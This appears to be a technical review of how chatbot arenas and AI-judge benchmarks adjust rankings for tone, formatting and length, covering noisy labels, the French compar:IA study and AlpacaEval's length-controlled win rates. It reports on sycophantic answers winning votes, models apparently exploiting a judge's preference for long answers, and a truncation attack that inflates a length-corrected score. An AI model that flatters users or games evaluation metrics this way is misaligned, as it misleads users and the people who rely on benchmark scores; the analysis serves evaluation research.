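Still, the example shows a problem with using one coefficient per tone for all prompts. The coefficient for very negative tone is close to zero, perhaps because it averages prompts where sarcasm wins with prompts where it offends, so roasts are barely adjusted. Warm answers are adjusted more. Suppose a user asks for a cheerful birthday message, and one model writes a cheerful message while the other writes a flat one. The regression attributes part of the first model's win to its tone and gives it less credit, even though the user asked for that tone. A separate coefficient for such prompts would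 make the problem worse, because it would be large and remove most of the credit. It would be better to leave tone out of the regression wherever the user has asked for one.

Adjusting for agreement with the user raises the same difficulty, but there is better data on it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claim in 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons where the user had made one. The winning answer was the more agreeable one in 28% of cases and the less agreeable one in 20%, a gap of 8.6 points before rounding. The gap was 14 points on valid factual claims, and a ranking should keep that preference because agreeing with a user who is right is helpful. It was 23 points on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where voters were rewarding answers for endorsing a mistake.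 A single coefficient for agreeableness would treat these two preferences the same way.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That is fair as an average over their three datasets, but it fits the arena less well, because the gap on invalid moral claims there is the largest in their main breakdown.

A label can miss this distinction. *FIGS* (2026) built 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and reasoning. One reply in each pair then reached the conclusion the facts supported, and the other endorsed the user's view. An existing label for "validation" flagged all the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones.

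People sometimes choose flattery even when it brings them nothing useful. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Because the researchers set the chatbots' styles, this is stronger causal evidence than any correlation in arena votes, though picking a chatbot to talk to is a different task from judging an answer. People don't always prefer friendliness, either. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that preferred answers in several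 preference datasets sounded about 4% less human-like than rejected ones, with greetings as an exception.

Sentiment control has no term for confidence, the tone that should worry arena operators most. In 10,000 arena conversations from 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that voters tended to favour answers with more confident statements and to disfavour those that admitted limits or uncertainty. The associations were 0.10 and −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.16 for verbosity. They considered each trait separately, and their labeller also tended to call confident answers factually correct, so some of the 0.10 may reflect accuracy. But a confident, unfounded answer in calm, factual prose would be labelled "neutral". That label has a negative coefficient, so sentiment control would, if anything, slightly raise the score of a model that gives such answers.

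### What a noisy label leaves behind

Chen and colleagues report no check of their tone labels against human judgement. The nearest evidence comes from Findeis and colleagues, two of whom labelled 101 arena comparisons without seeing the labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where both the people and the model marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same answer 95% of the time for verbosity and 84% for confidence. The two people agreed 89% of the time on verbosity, but only 67% on confidence. A better labelling model won't entirely fix the lower agreement on confidence, because people themselves disagree about which answer sounds more confident.

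Errors in the tone labels weaken the adjustment, leaving part of tone's effect in the scores. Suppose a model is no better than its rivals but writes very warmly, and voters like warmth. The regression is meant to compare the model with its rivals at equal tone. But when the labeller calls one of this model's answers neutral, there is a fair chance that the answer was warm, while the same label on a rival's answer is more likely to be right. Among answers with the same label, the model's are therefore still slightly warmer, so it wins more than its share and its adjusted score is too high. Statisticians call the remaining distortion *residual confounding*, although tone, like length, is strictly a mediator here.

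In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) prove a formula for the size of this error in a linear regression. The error is the product of the true variable's effect, the variance of the noise in its measure, and the slope from regressing the exposure (here, which model wrote the answer) on that measure, divided by the variance in the exposure that the measure leaves unexplained.

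Put the model and the true tone on a scale where each has variance 1. Let γ be the effect of tone on the outcome, ρ the correlation between model and tone, and λ the label's *reliability*, the share of the variation in the labels that reflects real differences in tone. The noise then has variance (1 − λ)/λ, the slope is λρ, and the unexplained variance is 1 − λρ². For a model with no true effect, the regression still credits it with

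$$\gamma\rho\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda\rho^2}$$

Without any adjustment it would get γρ. Take γ = 1, ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.7. The unadjusted credit is 0.60 and the adjusted credit is 0.24, so 40% of the undeserved advantage remains. Other values give these remainders:

| Correlation of model and tone | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52% | 32% | 11% |
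| 0.6 | 61% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 69% | 37% |

As the bottom row shows, the more distinctive a model's tone, the larger the share of its unearned lead it keeps after adjustment. This is a problem because distinctive models were the reason for adjusting. Dalal and colleagues make the same point about smoking, which is now so closely tied to poverty that controlling for a rough measure of poverty is riskier than it was in the 1970s.

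The arena's regression is logistic, so it follows this formula only approximately. The labels are also categories, and *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) points out that when a yes-or-no label is wrongly "yes", the true value must be "no". The error therefore depends on the true value, whereas the formula assumes the two are unrelated. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn of substantial bias even when labels are more than 90% accurate.

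A more serious problem is that the labeller may misread some models more than others. Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 relabel about 5,000 comparisons that Gemini had already labelled. The measure of how much more casually GPT-5.1 Chat writes than GPT-4o was 0.03 with Gemini's labels and 0.63 with Claude's. The two labellers disagreed much less on most traits and usually ranked the models similarly. But when errors differ by model, the remaining bias can go in either direction. In sentiment control, a Google model labelled the answers of both Google's models and their competitors.

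### More votes and more controls

Collecting more votes doesn't reduce the error left by an imperfect measure. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a summer in which hot days increase both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between the two. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, only lowered the correlation from 0.49 to 0.33, and a false link remained in 92% of repeated simulations. Larger samples made the false finding more likely, because they gave the regression more power to detect the effect of temperature that the noisy ratings missed.

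Adding more controls reduces confounding, but slowly. In *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, Press (2025) used a US drug survey with 56,705 respondents to test a deliberately implausible idea, that drinking alcohol directly leads people to inhale substances like spray paint and glue. With controls for age, income, education, health and so on, drinking predicted the use of all eleven inhalants. Press then added controls for the use of marijuana, seven hallucinogens and cigarettes, bringing the total to more than 20. The associations shrank each time, but those for spray paint, amyl nitrite and nitrous oxide remained statistically significant. A taste for thrills would explain all of these habits, but none of the controls measures it directly.

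Press also simulated surveys in which every answer partly reflects one hidden trait and no answer affects any other. If every pair of answers has correlation *r*, and the regression has *k* predictors including the one of interest, the false coefficient is roughly 3*r*/*k*. With *r* = 0.1, this gives about 0.30 with no controls, 0.06 with four and 0.03 with nine.

Arena features may behave somewhat like this, if lists, emoji and a cheerful tone all partly reflect a general polish that some developers train for. Adjusting for emoji and tone as well would then remove a little more of a polished model's unearned lead, but not all of it. Changing one aspect of tone can also change another. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to be friendly in everyday conversation while holding length roughly constant,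 and six of them came across as less professional. A coefficient for friendliness estimated from such answers would include any effect of the lost professionalism on votes.

Researchers can at least measure the noise in a label. *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) describes how to correct an estimate when the classifier's error rates are known. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends labelling a sample by hand, without looking at the outcome, then measuring the bias in that sample and subtracting it. Egami and Shin combine several imperfect labels instead of using hand labels, assuming that the labels' errors are independent given the true label and the text's features. That assumption seems optimistic for tone, since two language models could easily both mistake politeness for warmth. Hand-labelling a few hundred answers from each of the most distinctive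 models would cost little compared with running an arena, and would show whether the labeller treats Grok's and Claude's answers alike.

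## A French arena's test of whether adjusted rankings track capability better

Chatbot Arena's researchers could only check their adjusted ranking against people's impressions of the models. Zilinskas and colleagues, whose French estimates appear in earlier sections, tested whether raw or adjusted arena rankings agreed better with benchmarks that don't depend on votes.

The study's votes come from compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas works on the platform, which now applies style control by default. The study found little support for that default, so bias in the platform's favor seems an unlikely explanation for the result.

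### The voters and what they had read

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for the general public that requires no account. About 89% of prompts are in French, and about a third are about science, technology or education. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. The site's ranking page, *From votes to a leaderboard*, states that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and not the accuracy of the answers.

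Zilinskas and colleagues used the data released in July 2026 and kept 137,293 French-language battles with a clear winner. The site paired the models at random in 72% of them, and users picked the pair in 19%. The main results hardly change when the analysis includes only random pairs.

Visitors can keep chatting after they vote, and in 11% of these battles they did. Measuring the finished conversation would count text the voter had not yet seen as part of the winner's answer. The researchers therefore rebuilt each answer as it stood at the time of the vote, leaving out any hidden reasoning they could identify.

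### How the estimates shrink

The full regression has 13 presentation features: five kinds of formatting, length, three readability formulas, two measures of vocabulary and two of sentence length. Like Scale AI's regression, it uses the raw difference between the two answers on each feature, so its coefficients are not comparable with Chatbot Arena's. The figures below show how much the odds of winning rise when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

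| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | | | +16.8% |

The last column covers only 127,092 battles, mostly because some answers were too short for the language measures. This smaller sample does not explain the lower estimate for bold. On the same battles, the estimate for bold is +20.4% (about 32 rating points) with formatting features alone, and +11.0% (about 18 points) when length and language are added. The estimate for lists nearly disappears, and the remaining 1.7% is not statistically significant.

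Vocabulary variety has a larger estimate than bold, but it is easy to measure badly. The obvious measure is the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text grows, because writers reuse common words such as "the" and "of". A 100-word answer might contain 70 different words, a ratio of 0.70, while a 1,000-word answer contains 400, a ratio of 0.40, even though the second writer's vocabulary is no poorer.

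In the full regression, a higher type-token ratio goes with 26.3% lower odds of winning. The ratio is probably acting partly as a second measure of length, since longer answers have lower ratios, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that voters dislike varied vocabulary. The length coefficient shrinks a lot when the language features are added, so the +8.3% for length understates how strongly longer answers tend to win.

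The *moving-average type-token ratio*, or MATTR, avoids the problem. It takes the ratio within a 50-word window, slides the window through the answer and averages the results. In the French data, its correlation with length is only 0.05. Its association with winning also holds under several changes of definition. The association falls to +11.7% when common French function words are left out, and to +13.3% when capitalised words are left out as a rough way of excluding names.

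It's doubtful that MATTR belongs in a correction for presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling it vocabulary "richness" because technical terms and topic-specific language also raise it. An answer that gives five separate examples will use more different words than one that restates a single example five times. If voters prefer the first answer, subtracting that preference probably overcorrects.

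### Bold text across tasks and turns

A single coefficient for each feature hides large differences between tasks. The researchers sorted opening prompts into task types by French keywords, a method they had not validated, and about a third of prompts fell into "other". Among the rest, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 39% higher odds of winning on requests for advice, 35% on summaries and 27% on explanations. For translations, the estimate was 12% lower odds, with an interval that included zero. A model that uses bold in its translations may therefore lose rating points for formatting that did not help it win.

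Code blocks, which set off program text for easy copying, show the same problem. Their coefficient among the five formatting features is close to zero, but they were associated with 13% higher odds of an answer being preferred on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing tasks. Users probably prefer them on coding requests because they are useful there.

Bold also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full regression, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user had written one message before voting, and 3.1% higher odds when the user had written two or more. The figure for headers fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. The figures for length and MATTR fell less, and neither change was statistically significant.

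Users decided for themselves whether to continue, so those who wrote a second message may differ from those who didn't in more than how much they had read. Perhaps people swayed by bold text tend to vote after the first answer. The effect of bold would then look weaker in longer conversations even if reading more didn't help anyone see past formatting.

The fall in the estimate for bold text could also be an artefact of measurement. The researchers counted bold text across all the answers so far, so the count grows as a conversation goes on. If the twentieth bold phrase impresses voters less than the second, the estimated effect per phrase will shrink. But length accumulates in the same way and its estimate fell much less, which is some evidence against this explanation.

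Zilinskas and colleagues suggest another explanation, from educational psychology. Headings and emphasis are *signals* that show readers where the important material is. They cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies by Schneider and colleagues (2018), in which such signals helped learners retain and apply material. Voters may rely on these signals most when they have little other information, and less after seeing how each model handles a follow-up question or a correction.

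If that is right, some of the advantage of bold text comes from real help to the reader, but the evidence is thin. The meta-analysis covered teaching materials, and it did not find that the benefit depended on how much learners already knew, which was the closest thing it tested to a voter's knowledge of the models. The researchers say that the extension to arenas is their own. The idea could be tested by randomly adding or removing bold and headings while keeping the content fixed. If it is right, this should change more votes in one-message comparisons than in longer ones.

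### Large moves from small adjustments

Ratings adjusted for the five formatting features correlate at 0.985 with the raw ratings. Yet Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, falls from 3rd to 24th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. Ranks can shift this much despite the high correlation because the ratings are close together. On compar:IA's ranking of 16 June 2026, 34 points separated 20th place from 30th, and a difference of one standard deviation in the use of bold is worth about 30 points in the formatting regression.

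The full adjustment moves 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rises 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, falls 48. These changes in rank have little bearing on individual votes, since the raw and formatting-controlled ratings predict different winners in only 5.3% of battles.

The changes in ranking also don't show that formatting had biased the votes. A model's rating change under formatting control has a correlation of −0.98 with how heavily it formats, which is expected because the procedure subtracts points for formatting. Models that format more on average also tend to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 in the raw ranking and 0.46 after adjustment. Better models may format more because structure is part of a good answer, or voters may be rewarding something else that tends to come with formatting.

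The public leaderboard shows even larger moves. On 27 July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead will find the adjusted ranking more believable, but that expectation comes from other evaluations and prior beliefs, so it isn't an independent check. Some odd results also remain, such as Google's older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash ranking above Gemini 3.1 Pro, by ten places in the raw ranking and 15 in the adjusted one.

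### The comparison with benchmarks

The main comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply scores rise with capability. Apart from the slope, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The index leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style ratings, so arena votes don't enter into it.

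Zilinskas and colleagues fitted three rankings to the same 127,092 battles: a raw one, one controlling for the five formatting features, and one controlling for all 13 features. They then measured how well each agreed with the index and with six separate benchmarks, using only exact matches between model versions. Their measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The brackets below give the 95% interval for the change from the raw ranking.

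| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting controlled | All 13 features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 (−0.079 to +0.054) | 0.635 (−0.199 to +0.005) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 (−0.063 to +0.035) | 0.664 (−0.223 to +0.011) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 (−0.485 to +0.097) | 0.358 (−0.412 to +0.272) |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 (−0.527 to +0.035) |
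| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 (−0.149 to +0.073) | 0.336 (−0.364 to +0.022) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 (−0.367 to +0.209) | 0.303 (−0.806 to +0.182) |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 (−0.314 to +0.199) | 0.539 (−0.192 to +0.549) |

Controlling for formatting lowers the agreement in all seven rows. This is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because many of the same models appear in several rows and the Epoch index is built from benchmarks like the others. Every interval also includes zero. The last three rows provide almost no information, because with ten or twelve models, a few models swapping ranks can change a correlation a lot.

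The first two rows are more useful because their intervals limit how much the adjustment could have helped. At most, controlling for formatting might have raised agreement with the Epoch index by about 0.05, and the full adjustment by almost nothing. If voters' taste for formatting had made the ranking a much worse measure of capability, removing its effect should have helped more than that. The full adjustment looks worse than the formatting one on most rows, as expected if MATTR and length carry information about content.

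Neither adjusted ranking in the test is the kind that arenas publish. Chatbot Arena controls for length and markdown, and compar:IA's public leaderboard says it removes the influence of length and formatting. The test has one ranking that leaves length uncontrolled and another that adds seven language features to it. The two models that moved most on the public leaderboard, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, have no match in the Epoch index, so the comparison can't show whether their new places are better.

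The index may also overrate open-weight models. Epoch AI warns that their developers seem to tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. Several of the models that fall furthest in the French ranking are open-weight, including gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large, while most of the biggest risers are proprietary. If the benchmarks overrate open-weight models, moving those models down will reduce agreement with the index even when the move is correct. The researchers reached the same overall conclusion when they repeated the test leaving out one provider at a time, but this doesn't remove a bias that many providers share.

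Two other comparisons are no more conclusive. Huang and colleagues found that the benchmark progress of their ten agent-trained chatbots correlated at 0.73 with the raw human ratings and 0.72 with the adjusted ones. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared a different capability index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with six other measures across 20 models. These included both the ordinary and style-controlled Chatbot Arena ratings. The ordinary rating had the lowest correlation of the six, 0.75, so the style-controlled rating correlated with the index at least as strongly. This is mild evidence for adjustment, but it comes from a different arena and a small set of models.

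Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Controlling for formatting raised the agreement slightly in all four comparisons, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The largest, from 0.701 to 0.773, was with the style-controlled French ranking. Even a clear increase with that ranking would have been weak evidence that adjusted rankings track capability better, since two rankings can agree more because both have been adjusted for similar things.

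### Whether benchmarks are the right yardstick

Li and colleagues hoped that style control would better reflect a model's underlying ability. The French results don't support this when benchmarks are used as the measure of ability, which is a reasonable test. Benchmarks are much less useful for judging whether the adjustment is removing bias or removing helpfulness.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose voters' opinion of a model's content depends equally on capability and on unrelated qualities such as tact. A ranking by content alone would have a correlation of 0.71 with capability. Now suppose the developers of more capable models also train them to use attractive formatting that helps nobody, and this adds 0.3 to a model's rating for each unit of capability. The correlation between the raw ranking and capability rises to 0.79. A perfect adjustment would remove only this bias, yet the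 ranking's agreement with capability benchmarks would fall back to 0.71.

An adjustment can also raise the correlation with benchmark scores by removing something that really helps readers. Suppose formatting helps readers but is unrelated to capability, and its benefit varies half as much between models as capability does. The raw correlation is then 0.67, and removing the formatting advantage raises it to 0.71. So neither a rise nor a fall in the correlation is enough to tell a good correction from an overcorrection.

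Benchmarks also leave out much of what people want from a chatbot. Most of those in the table test whether a model can solve a problem, not whether it can explain the solution to a confused 14-year-old, and compar:IA's voters may well include such students. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and they found signs that Anthropic's models specialise in code and Google's in tasks with images. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared arena ratings with eight skills across 13 models and found that some skills tracked the ratings much better than others. Some skills, such as working with long documents, seldom come up in arena conversations.

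Huang and colleagues found that the chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, ranked eighth of ten with human voters. It had been trained to reason at length before answering, and in 8.6% of its arena answers the reasoning used up the entire length limit, so the site had to prompt it for a final answer. WildBench, in which an LLM judge rates chat answers, was the benchmark that agreed best with human voters, with a correlation of 0.95. But an LLM judge may favor long answers for the same reasons people do, so this agreement can't show that either judges helpfulness well.

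A better measure would record what happened after the answer, such as whether the pupil could then solve a similar problem or whether the code ran. Arena votes don't contain that information, and collecting it would take much more effort than a click.

### The case for publishing both rankings

Given these results, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its rank depends on the measured features of presentation, without implying that either rank is correct. They also want operators to say what the adjustment removes, including any credit for completeness, since longer or more structured answers may be better because they are more complete. Finally, they want operators to run experiments that vary the presentation while keeping the content the same.

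They also consider incentives. If developers train for arena rank and answers with bold text tend to win, developers have a reason to add bold text whether or not it helps anyone. This is a respectable argument for adjusting even when the adjusted ranking is no more accurate, because adjusting reduces the reward for decorating answers. The French data can't show whether developers do this, or how much useful structure answers would lose if developers stopped.

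Publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings is sensible, but the operator still has to choose which to show first. Most readers will probably look only at that one, and on compar:IA the choice decides whether they see GPT-5.3 in 1st place or 47th. The raw ranking has the stronger case for being the default when the operator presents the page as a record of what users prefer, as compar:IA does. To make an adjusted ranking the default, the operator would also have to argue that users would be better served without the preferences it removes.

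The researchers also say operators should specify the adjusted rankings in advance, which deserves more emphasis than they give it. Controlling for formatting alone lowers gpt-oss-120b by 19 places, and adding length and language lowers it by 48. An operator who picks the features after seeing the results can choose between those outcomes, and has no benchmark good enough to show which is right.

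## Length-controlled win rates for AI judges

A benchmark with an AI judge is easier to probe than an arena, where nobody assigns the length of an answer. The benchmark's designers can tell a model to write more, rerun the judge and see how the score changes. Dubois and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval in April 2024, four months before Chatbot Arena introduced style control. Their judge and the models they tested are long out of date, but their checks still show where this kind of correction works and fails.

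### The regression

AlpacaEval's fixed baseline, *b*, is GPT-4 Turbo, and a version of the same model judges it against the tested model, *m*. Dubois and colleagues fit the judge's preference probabilities with a logistic regression. In the notation of the earlier sections, it is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\left(\beta_m - \beta_b + \gamma_m \tanh\left(\frac{d_x}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,h_x\right)$$

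The first part is the difference between the two model coefficients. In the second, $d_x$ is how much longer *m*'s answer to instruction *x* is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\gamma_m$ is the style coefficient for length. The third part allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. In it, $h_x$ is the instruction's difficulty and the $\psi$s measure how strongly difficulty affects each model.

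The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A length difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so extra length has little further effect beyond about two standard deviations. Chatbot Arena's measure also levels off, but it depends on the ratio of the two lengths rather than the difference between them.

The difficulty term is an advantage over the arena's regression. If a model writes more on instructions that the baseline handles badly, it will win more often when its answers are long, and a regression without this term would attribute the extra wins to length. AlpacaEval can estimate difficulty because every model answers the same 805 instructions.

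Each model also has its own length coefficient, while the arena uses one for all models. This partly addresses the objection that one model's extra paragraphs may be worth more than another's. The drawback is that the coefficient comes entirely from the tested model's own answers, which its developer controls.

To get the *length-controlled win rate*, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all *N* instructions:

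$$\text{LC win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\beta_m - \beta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,h_x\big)$$

Ignoring difficulty, suppose a model's coefficient is 0.5 below the baseline's, its length coefficient is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. The regression predicts a log-odds of −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.11, which is a win rate of 53%. Without the length term, the log-odds is −0.5 and the win rate is 38%.

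The result still behaves like a win rate. When the baseline is compared with itself, the coefficients cancel, the difference in length is zero and tanh(0) = 0, so the prediction is σ(0), or 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). Since σ(−*z*) = 1 − σ(*z*), the two models' win rates still add up to 100%. Simpler corrections can lose this property. For example, dividing the longer model's 70% by 1.2 and the shorter model's 30% by 0.8 gives 58.3% and 37.5%, which add up to only 95.8%.

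The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters, longer than most models', so controlling for length raised most scores. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, at 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. An open model tuned by the company Snorkel, at 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The biggest falls were among open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

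### Asking the same model for more or less

The most direct check was to ask six models to answer either "with as much detail as possible" or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information. A score that depends less on length should change less across these prompts.

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: ordinary | Raw: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: ordinary | Controlled: concise |
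|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

The correction shrinks the spread in GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 41 points to 10, but its effect varies between models. On the log-odds scale, which doesn't compress low win rates, about a fifth of GPT-4 Turbo's spread remains and almost none of Mixtral's, compared with 58% for both Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and two thirds for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

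The remaining spread could be an effect of length that the regression missed, or a real difference in quality. A model that tries to be brief will sometimes leave out something the user needed, and its score should fall when that happens. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's remaining spread does come from its concise answers, which score 8 points below its ordinary ones, while its detailed answers score less than 2 points above.

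The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts any change in the score as a fault. Even a score that didn't depend on the answers would pass perfectly. The table is good evidence that the correction makes the benchmark harder to exploit by asking for longer answers, but it gives little indication of whether the corrected score is right.

### Gaming the correction

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. A *length-balanced* win rate averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's with the win rate on instructions where it was shorter. A *length-normalised* win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

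| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column comes from an attack on the length correction. The attacker takes GPT-4's answers, leaves unchanged those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cuts the rest to a few characters. The resulting chatbot is useless, and its raw win rate is 3.7%. But it wins when its answer is as long as the baseline's and loses when its answer is far shorter, which is the pattern that a strong effect of length would produce. The regression therefore fits a large length coefficient, and when the length term is set to zero, it predicts a win rate of 25.9%.

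To limit this, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length coefficients (*regularisation*). The model coefficient then accounts for poor performance first, and length explains only the rest. This cut the attacker's score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The length-balanced method did far worse because the few surviving answers can make up one of its two groups and so count for half the score.

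The attack in this demonstration wouldn't have helped, since even the weakest GPT-4 version in the published results scored 30.2% with its answers intact. But the sentence fragments scored 25.9%, about the same as Claude 2.1's ordinary answers, and a benchmark shouldn't rank the two so close together.

The same thing could happen without an attacker. Some models decline difficult or sensitive requests in a single sentence. If the judge marks those refusals down, the model's short answers will tend to lose, and the correction will score the model as if it had answered those requests in full. The penalty probably wouldn't help much, since Dubois and colleagues made it weak enough to leave ordinary models' scores almost unchanged.

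### What agreement with human votes can show

The main argument for the correction was that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The original correlation also left little room for improvement.

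The bigger problem is that length-controlled win rates were validated against human votes from Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues called the arena a "silver standard" and acknowledged that its voters may focus on surface features. When LMSYS (2024) later controlled for length and markdown, the arena's ranking shifted noticeably, so presentation had influenced those votes too.

If people liked length half as much as the judge does, the correction that best reproduced their votes would remove only half of the judge's preference. Removing all of it would match the votes less well, even though it would come closer to the goal of comparing answers at equal length. The rise to 0.98 is therefore decent evidence that AlpacaEval had been rewarding length more than the arena's voters did, or at least rewarding a kind of length that they valued less, but it isn't evidence that the bias has gone.

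### Matching lengths instead of modelling them

Hu and colleagues collected human judgements that allow a better comparison. They treat the quality of an answer as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* includes correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and doesn't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, and tends to grow with length. In their experiments, telling a model to be illogical, biased or toxic lowered its win rate even when the estimated amount of information stayed about the same. Adding the two parts is an assumption, though, and it leaves out the possibility that information is worth more in a well-reasoned answer than in a muddled one.

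The AdapAlpaca benchmark holds length roughly fixed by comparing each of the tested model's answers with a reference answer from the same length range. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. This method needs no length coefficient and no estimate of how a model would have done at a length it didn't write.

They tried three ways of prompting GPT-4 and had both people and the AI judge compare the answers with each kind of reference. The third prompt asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. These are the resulting win rates:

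| GPT-4's instruction | People, original reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled figures with people's votes on the original reference, find gaps of up to 24 points, and conclude that the metric has inherent problems. That comparison is unfair because the length-controlled rate is meant to estimate the result at equal length. It should differ from votes on answers of unequal length whenever people care about length too.

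People's votes against the matched reference are a fairer test, and the gaps there are much smaller. The length-controlled rate is 6 points too high for the concise answers, 2 points too low for the detailed ones and nearly 10 points too low for the third kind. The last error is serious because people preferred those answers to the reference 59% of the time at similar lengths, while the length-controlled rate puts them slightly below GPT-4's ordinary answers. It seems that the prompt made the answers both longer and better, and that the regression overcorrected by removing some of the improvement along with the effect of length.

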